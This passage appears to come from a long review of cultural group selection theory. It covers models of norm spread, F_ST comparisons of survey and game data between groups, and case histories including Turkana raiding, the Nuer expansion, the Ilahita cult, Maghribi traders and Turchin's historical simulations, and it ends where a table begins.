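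In Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model, a norm can spread without groups failing because people copy only from a few neighbouring groups, which concentrates a successful group's influence on a few others. The payoff rules of the 2011 simulations can illustrate this. In a hypothetical village, nobody follows the norm at first, while everybody in the next village always follows it. A lone follower in the first village earns a tenth less than the other villagers, and followers earn more than the rest only if they make up more than half the village. One time in fifty, a villager compares himself with someone from the next village.

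If the neighbours initially earn 10 per cent more than the villagers, followers of the neighbours' norm rise to about 17 per cent of the village and stay there, because the influence of the local norm offsets the neighbours' example. If the neighbours earn 60 per cent more, followers pass half of the village, and copying among villagers then spreads the norm to the rest. The converted village can then influence villages beyond it.

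This can be faster than conquest because no group has to collapse first, and several neighbours can change at once. It can also combine norms that arose in different groups, whereas conquest replaces one group's customs with another's. But the example shows that the speed depends a lot on contact. The village needs well over a hundred rounds of comparison before more than half its people follow the norm. That might take a few years if people reconsidered their habits every fortnight, and more than a century if they did so once a year. A norm with modest benefits may not spread this way at all.

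In 2009 Boyd and Richerson modelled migration from poorer to richer groups. Migrants join people who already follow the norm, so they can adopt it without breaking their neighbours' rule. Boyd and Richerson found that when groups convert newcomers quickly enough to stay different from one another, the norms that make a society attractive become the most common but never eliminate their rivals. When migration overwhelms local conversion, the result also depends on the initial sizes of the sending and receiving societies. Migration can spread norms faster than conquest for the same reason that imitation can.

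### Does cultural copying help or hinder cooperation?

Lehmann, Marcus Feldman and Kevin Foster argued in 2008 that cultural transmission can hinder the evolution of helping. They found that helping spread under a narrower range of conditions when people imitated the successful than when parents passed the trait to their children, as they do genes. When parents pass on the trait, helpful groups send out surplus offspring, so the descendants of helpers compete less with one another than they do when the trait spreads by imitation.

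Boyd and colleagues replied in 2011 that they had never claimed every form of culture favours cooperation. In the main 2008 model, helping is a losing strategy in every group, so no group can maintain it. A supplementary version does have two stable norms, but copying is too weak, relative to the flow of ideas between groups, to keep the groups different. Lehmann and Feldman also found that conformist learning made it harder for rare altruists to increase. In that model the whole population mixes every generation, so any group with many altruists breaks up before conformity can keep altruism common in it.

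The two sides therefore disagree more about how strong copying is than about the mathematics. Lehmann and colleagues suggested that large groups could also differ because many people learn from the same prominent person. If half the members of a group learn from one teacher, the chance that any two members both learned from that teacher is a quarter, however large the group. Evidence from a Fijian village of 210 people suggests that real teachers have less influence. Researchers asked 146 people whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants, and estimated from the answers that two people had only a 3 to 5 per cent chance of sharing a source. This estimate assumes that people learn from those they would consult, and norms of fairness may spread differently from practical knowledge.

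Boyd and colleagues also point to the boundary between Romance and Germanic languages, which has stayed roughly where the Roman advance stopped two thousand years ago, although many people have crossed it. Language differences persist easily because nobody gains by speaking German among French speakers, but Boyd and colleagues add that people on either side differ measurably in their economic behaviour. They accept that Lehmann's models may fit smaller groups, such as bands or villages within a people, where chance could produce most of the differences.

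Claire El Mouden and colleagues argued that natural selection should eliminate copying that leaves people worse off. The usual reply is that conformity serves people well in most of life. Henrich and Boyd add that situations that call for cooperation, from harvest rituals and meat sharing to paying taxes, are too varied to be easy to recognise as a separate class. The strength of the objection depends on how much people lose by copying. It is strong against a theory in which conformity alone makes people give up 10 units a year, but much weaker if conformity only leads them to spend 0.01 units on punishing, because selection against such a small loss would be weak. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* (2019), a review of Boyd's book *A Different Kind of Animal*, notes that he particularly emphasises blind imitation in explaining how innovations spread, so the dispute also applies to later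 versions of the theory.

Another criticism is that the account presupposes the cooperation it is meant to explain. The thresholds in the table apply to a village where nearly everyone already works and fines. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a village where nobody does either is equally stable, and both successful simulations described above begin with one cooperative group.

Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways the first group with the norm might arise. Chance could tip a small group over the threshold. The norm could also spread along with a skill. For example, if a change in the weather made a lakeside village depend on its low-status fishermen, who happened to cooperate closely, villagers who copied their fishing might copy their cooperation too. Finally, a shared experience could change many minds at once, as defeat in 1945 seems to have turned the Japanese from militarism towards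 pacifism. These are plausible, and one success among many groups could be enough, but Boyd and colleagues don't estimate how often any of them happens. Members could also agree on a system of fines because they expect to benefit from it, in which case foresight would explain the origin of the norm.

### Whether the models predict altruists

Boyd later held the normative version described earlier, in which competition selects among already stable arrangements and does not produce altruists. On this view, a soldier who fights because deserters face disgrace is not an altruist, even if his whole people benefits from the rule that makes him fight.

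Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, nonetheless regard punishing as a sacrifice. The two positions are close when nearly everyone complies, because a punisher in the invented village then gives up only 0.01 units a year. But if 30 of the 100 villagers began to shirk, each punisher would lose 3 units a year by punishing them all. Workers would still do better than shirkers if at least 40 villagers went on fining, but conformity would have to be hundreds of times stronger to keep them doing so.

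## Surveys of how much neighbouring groups differ

In the simulations, groups stayed different when people took up local habits faster than outsiders arrived. To test whether real neighbouring groups differ enough for competition between them to matter, researchers since 2009 have mostly calculated F_ST from questionnaire responses.

### From answers to a number

Suppose researchers put a statement to equal numbers of people in two groups, such as "a man who runs away from a raid should pay a fine". If a share p₁ agrees in the first group and a share p₂ in the second, and p̄ is the average of the two, then the share of the variation that lies between the groups is

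F_ST = (p₁ − p₂)² / [4 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)]

If 80 per cent agree in one group and 40 per cent in the other, F_ST is 0.16/0.96, or about 0.17. Researchers repeat the calculation for every question and average the results.

The numbers look small even when the groups plainly disagree. The table uses the example of a statement that half of all respondents accept, and also gives the factor by which the group effect must exceed the individual cost under the simple threshold given earlier.

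| F_ST | Agreement in the two groups | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 52% and 48% | 499 |
| 0.01 | 55% and 45% | 99 |
| 0.08 | 64% and 36% | 11.5 |
| 0.2 | 72% and 28% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 89% and 11% | 0.7 |

### Countries, parties and religions

Bell and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind. They used the World Values Survey, a repeated questionnaire on beliefs and attitudes in many countries, to calculate F_ST for 150 pairs of neighbouring countries, and found an average of 0.08. Genetic differences between neighbours, taken from a 1994 compilation by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues, were about a tenth as large. At these values, a costly norm would need a group effect eleven or twelve times the individual cost if people inherited it culturally, and well over a hundred times if they inherited it genetically. Eleven times is still a lot, so the comparison does not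 make cultural selection on large groups likely for any given norm. In a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*, Bell and colleagues say that their cultural F_ST is too low.

Later genetic work has, if anything, widened the gap. Handley and Mathew note in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* that the largest genetic F_ST among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in one Congolese province was 0.002, and that critics regard Bowles's higher 2006 estimate as inflated.

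In 2016 Richerson, Baldini and colleagues extended the comparison to other surveys, including opinion polls from Africa, California and the Arab countries and a Scottish health survey. They divided respondents by nation, region, religion, ethnicity, political allegiance and economic position. The F_ST values were consistently above 0.01, and above 0.6 for some traits. Almost no norm could meet the threshold at 0.01, but at 0.6 a norm could meet it even if the individual lost more than the group gained. Richerson and colleagues point out that small increases at the low end matter most, since moving from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the required ratio of group gain to individual loss from 99 to 19.

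The high values in this set deserve some suspicion. The team picked questions on themes relevant to how well a group performs, such as immigration, state control of the economy and strict religious codes, and some estimates rest on only one or two questions. People who want the state to run the economy tend to join parties that want the same, so a large difference between parties may only show that members chose their party for its views. Holding an opinion about immigration also demands very little of a person. The threshold applies to burdensome norms, which people have more reason to abandon, so groups that disagree sharply about policy may differ much less in how willing their members are to make sacrifices.

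National borders also may not separate the groups that compete. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues applied the same method to the World Values Survey to measure how much other populations differ psychologically from Americans, on whom most psychological research relies. According to Handley and Mathew, the values were 0.10 to 0.20 between countries and as high as 0.12 within a single country. Some parts of one country may thus differ more than the average pair of neighbouring countries in the 2009 study. Handley and Mathew also doubt that we can learn much about earlier societies from modern states, because governments create differences by law, while the customs of societies without rulers arise informally.

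### Herders in northern Kenya

Handley and Mathew studied groups that compete directly and have no central rulers. The Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana herd cattle, camels, sheep and goats in arid northern Kenya. In the dry season they move their animals to the same pastures and wells, which they sometimes agree to share. At other times they raid one another, take livestock and drive the losers off good land. The researchers asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about raiding, crime and punishment, family life, helping, and customs that mark group membership.

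F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between the four peoples, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans of the same people and between territorial sections of the Turkana. The Turkana number about a million in Kenya and the Rendille about 60,000, so the larger differences are between groups far too big for kinship to hold together.

Some of the clan figures are no larger than chance would produce. The formula does not correct for sampling error, so two samples of 50 people from groups with identical views would give an F_ST of about 0.01 on average. Most of the clan samples outside the Turkana were not much larger than 50 people. The differences between peoples are much too large for sampling error to explain.

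An average over 49 statements can also mislead, because competition between groups acts on particular norms. Two peoples would average 0.18 if they gave identical answers to 40 statements and opposite answers to nine, but they could also average 0.18 by differing moderately on all 49. A costly norm among the nine could spread easily in the first case but would face a threshold of about four in the second. Handley and Mathew accept that the norms affecting a group's success matter most, but reply that people learn all kinds of rules from the same neighbours, so differences in one kind are a guide to differences in another. They add that nobody knows in advance which norms help a group to prosper.

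The second half of the study concerned whom people thought they should help. Participants heard 16 short stories in which a character could help a stranger, for example by sharing a well, or refrain from harming one, for example by not stealing animals. The stranger came from the character's own clan, from another clan of the same people, or from a neighbouring people, and each participant heard only one version. Participants judged whether the character had done the right thing.

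Approval of cooperation fell steeply as cultural difference rose. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a participant would approve. This held for both helping and not harming, and geographic distance had no significant effect. Handley and Mathew take this to confirm a prediction of cultural group selection. If competition is mainly between peoples, because that is where the cultural differences are, the surviving norms should oblige members to cooperate with their own people and not with others.

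The evidence for this is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The stories about a foreigner usually did not name the foreigner's people, so Handley and Mathew gave everyone who heard them the same F_ST, an average over all six pairings of the four peoples. Their analysis therefore mostly compares strangers from one's own clan, from another clan and from another people. It shows that herders feel they owe more to their own people than to foreigners, as almost any account of ethnic loyalty would predict, but not that a Samburu herder is more willing to help a member of whichever foreign people has norms closest to his own.

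Only the Rendille heard stories that named the foreigner's people, and their answers showed the opposite pattern. Members of both Rendille clans approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with the other Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. Handley and Mathew explain that the Rendille are few and militarily weak, that they depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu, and that their elders may have deliberated and agreed on this norm. That is plausible, but critics of cultural group selection offer the same kind of explanation for norms in general.

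Another complication is that geographic distance and F_ST were correlated at 0.93 in this sample, so their effects can hardly be separated statistically. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about raiding, which best predicted cooperation, were the least correlated with distance, at 0.63. They think distance makes groups differ, and competition then favours cooperation within each group. But cooperation may also make groups more similar, since people who already trust and visit one another have more chances to copy one another's customs.

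Handley and Mathew also argue that rival theories cannot account for the results. If generosity to strangers were a habit left over from life among acquaintances, people should favour strangers who live nearby, but distance made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence, because distance was closely correlated with cultural difference. Their argument about raiding is better. Turkana norms forbid raids on nearly a million other Turkana and encourage raids on everyone else. In one Turkana section, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Handley and Mathew say that if members simply adopted rules that benefited them, they would have extended the ban on raiding to their neighbours. But a people that stopped raiding unilaterally would go on losing cattle, and no authority over both sides can punish whoever breaks a truce. Bargaining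 among self-interested people could therefore produce peace within a people and war outside it without selection between groups.

Participants gave opinions in both halves, first about norms and then about imaginary cases, so the study does not record what anyone did. However, age-mates can beat and fine a Turkana man who shows cowardice in a raid, so the boundary that people draw in the imaginary cases matches one they enforce in war.

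Beheim and Bell cite the Kenyan study as consistent with the standard model, in which cooperating is a sacrifice, but they expect a different pattern where groups gain by exchange. Neighbouring groups that trade with each other, or can turn to each other after a bad harvest, might develop norms of generosity to outsiders even though the F_ST between them is high.

### Villages of the same people

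In *Demography and ecology drive variation in cooperation across human populations*, Lamba and Mace (2011) objected that earlier experiments on cooperation had mostly sampled one community per society, which makes it impossible to separate culture from environment. They instead studied 16 communities of the Pahari Korwa, an Indian people who gather forest products and farm small plots. Because all 16 belong to one ethnic group, differences in language and descent cannot explain why one community cooperates more than another.

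The villagers played a public goods game with money and another game with salt. About 4 per cent of the variation in money contributions lay between villages. Lamba and Mace considered this roughly comparable to the 12 per cent that Henrich's team had found between societies in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Age and the number of festival guests a person invited predicted contributions of money. In the salt game, the predictors were village size and the player's number of adult sisters. Lamba and Mace concluded that demography and ecology drive much of the variation that others had attributed to culture.

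Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that 12 is three times 4, and that they had sampled several communities at most of their sites. Across five measures of behaviour in the second phase of their project, which covered 16 sites, 10 to 38 per cent of the variation lay between sites and only 1.8 to 4.5 per cent lay between communities at the same site. These shares are the same kind of quantity as F_ST, and because the players were dividing real money, they partly address the complaint that questionnaires capture only opinions. However, the societies ranged from Fiji to Siberia, and few of them have ever competed with one another.

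Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, 27 per cent of the variation in a public goods game lay between villages, against 13 per cent in the ultimatum game. Henrich and colleagues use this to argue that public goods games produce larger differences, so the gap between societies in such a game might be six times what Lamba and Mace found between villages. That is a long extrapolation from a single people. The Tsimane result also supports Lamba and Mace, because it shows that villages sharing a language and a history can differ more in one game than whole societies do in another. A later study of nine Tsimane communities found that a person's village still predicted how he or she played after allowing for village size and distance to market. The villages may have customs of their own, in which case the relevant cultural group is smaller than the Tsimane as a whole.

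The two sides also disagree about what a correlation between cooperation and the environment means. Henrich and colleagues argue that norms themselves adapt to local conditions, so evidence that cooperation varies with village size or livelihood does not show that norms are absent. They suggest testing this by checking whether behaviour follows the conditions of the group as a whole but not those of individuals within it. Without such a test, their reply would be hard to refute, because any link between environment and behaviour could be attributed to an adapted norm.

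They also say that norms apply to particular situations, so people may treat salt and money differently, and that a game which reminds players of no local rule will bring out other motives, such as concern for kin. A later study of the Pahari Korwa gives this some support. When they played the ultimatum game, the offers people made were unrelated to the offers they would accept, and there was no sign of a fairness norm shared by the whole people. If the Pahari Korwa have no common norm for such games, their villages are a poor test of whether common norms explain behaviour elsewhere. But it would then be unsafe to assume that every other people in such comparisons has one.

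Comparing different peoples in the same place would separate culture from environment more directly, but the few such comparisons that Henrich and colleagues describe gave mixed results. In New Guinea, two villages of different language groups 1.5 kilometres apart made similar offers in the ultimatum game. In the Ecuadorian Amazon, two ethnic groups living in one village made very different offers. The New Guinea result suggests that shared surroundings or contact can outweigh a difference of language, but the Ecuadorian result suggests that they do not always outweigh cultural differences.

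Wu, Ji, Mace and colleagues later ran economic games in 36 villages in southwestern China. *Cooperation is related to dispersal patterns in Sino-Tibetan populations* (2015) reports that people were less cooperative towards other villagers where few men or women moved away at marriage. This counts against a simple contrast between culture and circumstance, because customs about who moves at marriage affect people's circumstances by changing whom they live beside and compete with.

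### Camps that keep changing their members

The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, often move from camp to camp. In a 2018 study, Kristopher Smith, Coren Apicella and colleagues had members of different camps play public goods games. People in the same camp gave similar amounts, but giving differed between camps, which suggests that differences in cooperation do not depend on stable membership. Beheim and Bell cite the study for a high F_ST between camps.

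Hadza could be adjusting to the camp they join, as models of rapid copying assume, or choosing companions who give as much as they do. Earlier work on Hadza social networks found that people who gave the same amount were more likely to have ties with each other, which is consistent with both explanations. Group size also plays a part. The anthropologist Frank Marlowe found that Hadza in larger camps made higher offers. Among the Pahari Korwa, however, larger villages cooperated less over salt.

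The high F_ST between Hadza camps matters less for cultural group selection than a lower F_ST between the Turkana and the Samburu. A camp's generosity can help its norm spread only if it lasts long enough for the camp to outdo another, and measurements from a single visit cannot show how long it lasts. If people adjust their behaviour to each new camp, a camp's generosity may depend on who lives there that season rather than on a lasting custom that could be passed on.

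## Case histories of groups that displaced or absorbed their neighbours

A questionnaire records groups at one moment, so historical evidence is needed to tell whether a norm helped the people who held it to outlast their neighbours. The cases that proponents of cultural group selection cite vary widely in how clearly the norm responsible can be identified.

### How often groups fail in New Guinea

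Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, tried to measure how fast replacement, the slowest route, could spread a trait. They used accounts of New Guinea, where anthropologists had recorded wars among small farming communities outside state control. They calculated the share of groups lost per generation of 25 years, so a district that lost 10 of its 50 clans over 50 years lost roughly a tenth per generation. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that the results ranged from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. The Mae Enga, a highland people whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had studied, lost 18 per cent of their clans in a generation.

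Extinction in these figures usually meant that a clan lost a war and broke up, and most of its members went to live with relatives in other clans.

Soltis and colleagues concluded that a trait that helped groups survive would need 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups. A short calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose groups without a norm disappear at a rate e per generation, groups with it never do, and surviving groups of either kind are equally likely to settle the empty land. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation, and it must rise 81-fold for the norm to spread from 10 to 90 per cent of groups.

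| Share of groups without the norm lost per generation | Years to go from 10% to 90%, if groups with the norm never fail | Years, if groups with the norm fail half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 6,800 | 13,600 |
| 16.7% (median) | 600 | 1,150 |
| 31.3% (highest) | 290 | 540 |

The last column is probably more accurate, since clans lose wars for many reasons. In the simulation described earlier, a group without the norm had a 1.5 per cent chance of dying out each year, or about 31 per cent per generation, which is the top of the New Guinea range.

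These figures limit how fast a norm could spread in this way, but they don't identify one that did. Turchin also objects that in New Guinea clans die out often while whole cultural groups rarely do. When one Mae Enga clan destroys another, people with nearly the same customs take over the land, so selection has little variation to act on. If clans there differed as little as the Kenyan clans described earlier, whose F_ST was at most 0.058, a costly norm would need a group effect at least sixteen times the individual cost to spread. Refugees also take the losing clan's habits into other clans unless their hosts convert them.

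Soltis and colleagues concluded that group extinction is too slow to explain changes that take less than about 500 years. Many changes in human history have been faster. In the New Guinea highlands, the sweet potato arrived only a few centuries ago, and large networks of ceremonial exchange developed afterwards. Polly Wiessner and Akii Tumu, who collected the oral history of the Enga, describe clans buying rituals from neighbours whose success they admired.

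### The borrowed cult of Ilahita

The anthropologist Donald Tuzin studied such borrowing at Ilahita, a village of Arapesh-speaking yam growers in the Sepik region of northern New Guinea. Villages there usually split once they passed about 300 people, because quarrels between clans drove families away. Ilahita had about 1,500 people when Tuzin lived there around 1970.

In the late nineteenth century the Abelam, an expanding people to the south, were driving others off their land, and many refugees came to Ilahita. The villagers adopted the Abelam men's cult, the Tambaran. It divided the men into halves that cut across the clans and gave each man ritual partners in the other half. Partners competed to grow yams for each other and initiated each other's sons. A man who wanted his sons to become full members of the village so needed the goodwill of people outside his immediate kin, which made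 it harder for a quarrel to split the village.

The norm was costly, since men worked for feasts at which others ate the produce, and it spread by imitation within a generation or two. Tuzin argued that the villagers altered the cult to fit their own clans, and that these changes bound a large population together without anyone intending it. This weakens Pinker's objection that people adopt foreign institutions because they understand how those institutions work.

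The cult held the village together through an obligation between ritual partners, but it also enforced a deception. Men told women and children that the sounds of hidden instruments were the voices of spirits, and masked men sometimes killed people in the spirits' name.

It is also uncertain how much of the village's size the cult explains. Men's cults were common in the Sepik region, and most of the villages that had them stayed small. Fear of the Abelam gave families a strong reason to stay in a large village whatever its rituals. The cult's survival for decades after the colonial government stopped village warfare is evidence in its favour, because the normative version of the theory predicts that a rule will persist when members enforce it on one another. The cult ended in 1984, when men in a Christian revival revealed its secrets to the women.

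### The Nuer and the Dinka

The Nuer of what is now South Sudan expanded by conquest, and much faster than the New Guinea rates would suggest. Between about 1820 and 1890, or about three generations, they roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly at the expense of the Dinka. They killed or drove out many Dinka, but they also took captives and accepted immigrants, who became Nuer, so Nuer customs spread much further than Nuer ancestry. E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer in the 1930s, estimated that people of Dinka descent made up at least half of most Nuer tribes.

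The Nuer and the Dinka herded cattle on the same floodplains, spoke related languages and fought with spears. The Dinka were more numerous, so neither better weapons nor greater numbers can explain why the Nuer took land from them. In *The Nuer Conquest* (1985), Raymond Kelly found that the main difference was in marriage payments. A Nuer groom's family had to hand over more cattle than a Dinka family did, and the minimum did not fall much when herds shrank. Nuer households therefore kept more cattle per person and needed more dry-season pasture, which they took from the Dinka.

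Kelly also attributes the Nuer's success against the Dinka to their having larger tribes. The Nuer organised themselves by descent, so they could go on counting distant relatives as allies as their numbers grew. Dinka political groups formed around people who camped together in the wet season, and they tended to divide when they outgrew the camp. In 1961 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had made the related argument that feuding Nuer kin groups would combine against an outsider.

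Rules of fair dealing played some part. Evans-Pritchard reported that members of a Nuer tribe recognised a duty to settle killings by paying cattle to the victim's kin, but that this duty did not apply between tribes. Compensation kept feuds from breaking up the force that raided the Dinka. The Dinka paid compensation too, so the difference was in how many people the rule covered. The marriage payment is an even less obvious example of a costly prosocial norm, since it burdened the groom's family and benefited the bride's. If Kelly is right, it helped the Nuer by making them want more land.

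The historian Douglas Johnson has since emphasised floods, alliances and intermarriage in relations between the Nuer and the Dinka. If high water pushed the Nuer out of their homeland, they would have needed new pasture regardless of how much they paid for brides. Comparing only these two peoples cannot show why the Nuer expanded, because they differed from the Dinka in marriage payments, political organisation and starting territory at once.

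Another problem is that anthropologists study groups like the Nuer partly because they won. To know whether large descent groups or high marriage payments help a people expand, one would also need to count the peoples that had them and lost. Researchers have tried to do this with datasets covering many societies, which the next section discusses.

### Turkana raiding parties

The Nuer conquest happened too long ago for researchers to observe how its warriors disciplined one another. For *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) could ask living warriors among the Turkana, the Kenyan herders described earlier, who have no chiefs who can order men to fight. Sarah Mathew collected accounts of 88 raids during nine and a half months of fieldwork between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, the risk of raids made the surrounding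 settlements unsafe, so she recruited herders who had come to a border town to trade or water their animals.

Turkana raiders may go out in small groups to steal poorly guarded animals by stealth, or in large parties that expect a battle. The large parties averaged 315 men from many settlements and several territorial sections, most of whom were neither relatives nor everyday companions. Each man had about a 1 per cent risk of dying in such a raid and gained 11 cattle on average, compared with three in a stealth raid.

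*Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011), a news summary, reports that Mathew and Boyd interviewed 118 men. At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43 per cent of the raids, and in 45 per cent somebody behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The usual penalty for serious cowardice was to tie the man to a tree and beat him. If men deserted independently, 43 per cent would mean that only about one in 560 did so. Friends probably leave together, so the true share is likely higher, but still small for a force without commanders.

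The interests of small groups do not easily explain the Turkana ban on raiding one another. Mathew and Boyd described two raids to Turkana raiders, one against another people and one against another section of the Turkana. The listeners' own section would have shared in the spoils of either raid, but they approved warmly of the first and condemned the second. Mathew and Boyd conclude that the rules of war benefit the Turkana as a whole at the expense of smaller groups within them. Self-interest could still explain part of this, since a section that robbed other Turkana would lose allies against foreign raiders.

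Critics of the study have offered a simpler explanation. Men have their own reasons to beat a coward, because he endangers them, and raiding brings cattle and status to those who take part. The figures partly support this. Joining a battle instead of a stealth raid yields eight extra cattle for roughly 1 per cent more risk of death, which is worthwhile for anyone who values his life at less than about 800 cattle. But private gain explains less well why men fight at the front, since a man may do best by joining the raid and letting others do the dangerous work.

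The critics' argument also leaves the second-order free-rider problem unsolved, and the Turkana offer some of the best field evidence on it. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, told people about a fictitious warrior who sees another man show cowardice. In some versions he punishes the coward properly, and in others he does nothing, punishes too harshly or punishes an innocent man. Listeners disapproved far more of the warrior who did nothing than of the one who punished properly. They disapproved still more of harsh or mistaken punishment, and they judged it wrong for a man to punish on his own authority. A legitimate beating needs the agreement of the coward's age-mates, the men of about his age with whom he herds and fights.

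This only partly resembles the models in which people punish jointly or punish those who fail to punish. Nobody Mathew interviewed could report a case of someone being directly penalised for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures are rare or hard to see, or that mild disapproval is enough to prevent them. The models allow for the absence of such cases, since the threat of a penalty can work without being carried out. But without reported cases, the evidence that people punish those who fail to punish consists of opinions about stories.

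Turkana discipline is unusual in warfare without states. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes the more common pattern, in which men join a surprise attack if they like and may drop out beforehand, and a few keen fighters do much of the killing. Of 137 Yanomamo men in Venezuela who had taken part in a killing, 60 per cent had done so only once and a few more than ten times. Societies can evidently fight for a long time without a strong norm against desertion.

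Mathew and Boyd describe a Turkana norm of punishing cowards that competition between groups might have produced, but they do not trace its spread. The Turkana did expand in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the historian John Lamphear, working from oral traditions, found that they absorbed many outsiders. Nobody has shown that they punished cowards more reliably than the peoples they absorbed. More recently, at least one neighbour, the Pokot, was not far behind them in organisation. *Ethnic conflicts in North-West Kenya*, which covers fighting between the two groups from 1969 to 1984, describes both sides raiding in parties of several hundred men after weeks of preparation. If both sides can raise such a force, the norm may be a product of earlier competition, but it gives neither much advantage now.

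Hendrickson, Mearns and Armon (1996) argue in *Livestock Raiding Among the Pastoral Turkana of Kenya* that raiding changed from a customary practice that helped herders make a living into more predatory forms linked to famine. As the older generations lost authority, a permanent class of raiders, the Ngoroko, became responsible for much of the violence among the Turkana themselves. This fits a caution from Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003), who are proponents of cultural group selection, that selection between tribes cannot by itself account for human cooperation, partly because so much conflict takes place within tribes.

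### Honest agents in Mediterranean trade

The cases above offer little evidence about honesty, because success in war depends mostly on courage and numbers. Long-distance trade, however, depends on honesty. A medieval merchant who sent goods to a distant port needed an agent to sell them there, and the agent could keep part of the money and blame the market. The economic historian Avner Greif compared two groups that faced this problem. The Maghribi traders were eleventh-century Jewish merchants whose families had lived in North Africa, and their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. The merchants of Genoa traded around the Mediterranean in the twelfth century.

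In Greif's account, the Maghribis hired one another as agents, shared news of any who cheated, and all refused to employ a cheat until he had made amends. Genoese merchants each dealt with their own agents and knew little about how those agents had treated others. A Maghribi cheat therefore stood to lose more. Suppose an honest agent earns 10 coins a year more than he could in other work, and that he could steal 50. If only his employer dismisses him and another merchant hires him a year later, he loses 10 coins and still gains by stealing. If everyone shuns him for ten years, he loses 100. To deter the same theft, a Genoese merchant would have had to pay his agent over 50 coins a year more than the agent could earn in other work.

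Greif showed that a merchant can shun a cheat without making a sacrifice, so shunning need not raise the second-order problem again. A cheat whom nobody else will employ has no future earnings to protect, so a merchant would have to pay him more than an honest agent to keep him from stealing. Each merchant therefore does best by refusing to hire the cheat as long as he expects other merchants to refuse. The resulting honesty requires no altruism, and it is an equilibrium of the kind that competition between groups could select.

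Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie challenged Greif's account in 2012. They argued that the letters contain little good evidence of collective ostracism, and that the Maghribis used contracts and courts alongside reputation, much as European merchants did. Greif replied in the same journal that many of the lawsuits they cited had nothing to do with long-distance trade, that courts played a marginal part in relations with agents abroad, and that the letters do record collective punishment. If the threat of ostracism worked, few agents would have cheated and the letters would mention few punishments. A shortage of cases is therefore weak evidence against Greif, but it would take more than a handful of cases to distinguish his theory from ordinary concern for one's reputation. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the two groups differed much less than the comparison assumes, which leaves little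 for competition between them to select.

Even on Greif's reading, the Maghribis are an awkward example for cultural group selection, because their system did not spread. They expected trade through Jewish merchants from Italy to be profitable, but would not employ them as agents because outsiders were not part of the network that kept agents honest. Late in the twelfth century, Muslim merchants with political support forced the Maghribis out of the trade, and they merged into other Jewish communities. Genoa's trade grew, and as its merchants became too busy to keep track of one another's reputations, they began to rely on a formal legal system modelled on Roman law, which could also bind people they did not know. Greif thinks this let trade expand further than a closed network would have allowed. But Genoa also had warships and a government that fought for its merchants' access to foreign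 ports, and the Maghribis had neither, so their disappearance is weak evidence about which way of enforcing honesty was better.

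## Statistical tests on large historical datasets

Since 2013, Peter Turchin and his colleagues have tried to overcome the limits of single case histories by comparing many societies at once. Turchin is a proponent of the mechanism-neutral version of cultural group selection.

### Warfare on a simulated map

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tried to predict where and when the largest states arose in Africa and Eurasia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. They divided a map into squares 100 kilometres wide and placed an independent community in each square that had agriculture. Communities could have institutions that help hold large numbers of people together, such as a professional bureaucracy. The model represents the cost of these institutions by making communities gain them rarely and lose them easily. For example, if communities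 without an institution gained it once in 10,000 steps and those with it lost it once in 500, only about one community in 20 would have it at any time.

War could raise that share. Neighbouring states fought. A state was more likely to win if it was large and had many of the institutions, and an attacker was less likely to win if the defenders held high ground. The winner annexed the losing square and sometimes imposed its own institutions there, more often if it had better military technology. Large states tended to break up, but the institutions made this less likely. Military technology, such as chariots and later cavalry, started among the peoples of the Eurasian steppe and spread outwards.

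The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed. When the researchers removed the effect of spreading military technology, the figure fell to 16 per cent.

This is a good match for such a simple model, but it tests only part of the theory. The simulation contains no individual people, so a community's tendency to lose an institution stands in for everything its members might do to undermine it, such as dodging taxes or shirking military service. In terms of the Price equation, Turchin and colleagues assumed the loss within groups and worked out whether competition between groups could outweigh it.

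The historical data also record territory, not institutions. Most of the fit depends on the spread of horses and weapons from the steppe, and a model in which cavalry made conquest easier without changing institutions might produce a similar map. A later statistical study by the same four researchers has the same limitation. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) identified two predictors of where large societies arose, how long a region had farmed and how far it lay from the steppe, and neither is a norm.

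### Seventeen possible causes

The group next used Seshat, a databank of past societies that covers much more than territory. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) analysed its records of 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. To avoid sampling only famous early civilisations, Seshat's designers had chosen, in each of ten parts of the world, at least one region where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between.

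The researchers measured social complexity in three ways. Scale combined a society's population, its territory and the size of its largest settlement. Hierarchy was the average number of levels in its administration, army and settlements. Governance combined 11 signs of sophisticated government. They then tested 17 possible causes from five families.

| Proposed cause | What stood for it in the data | Result |
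|---|---|---|
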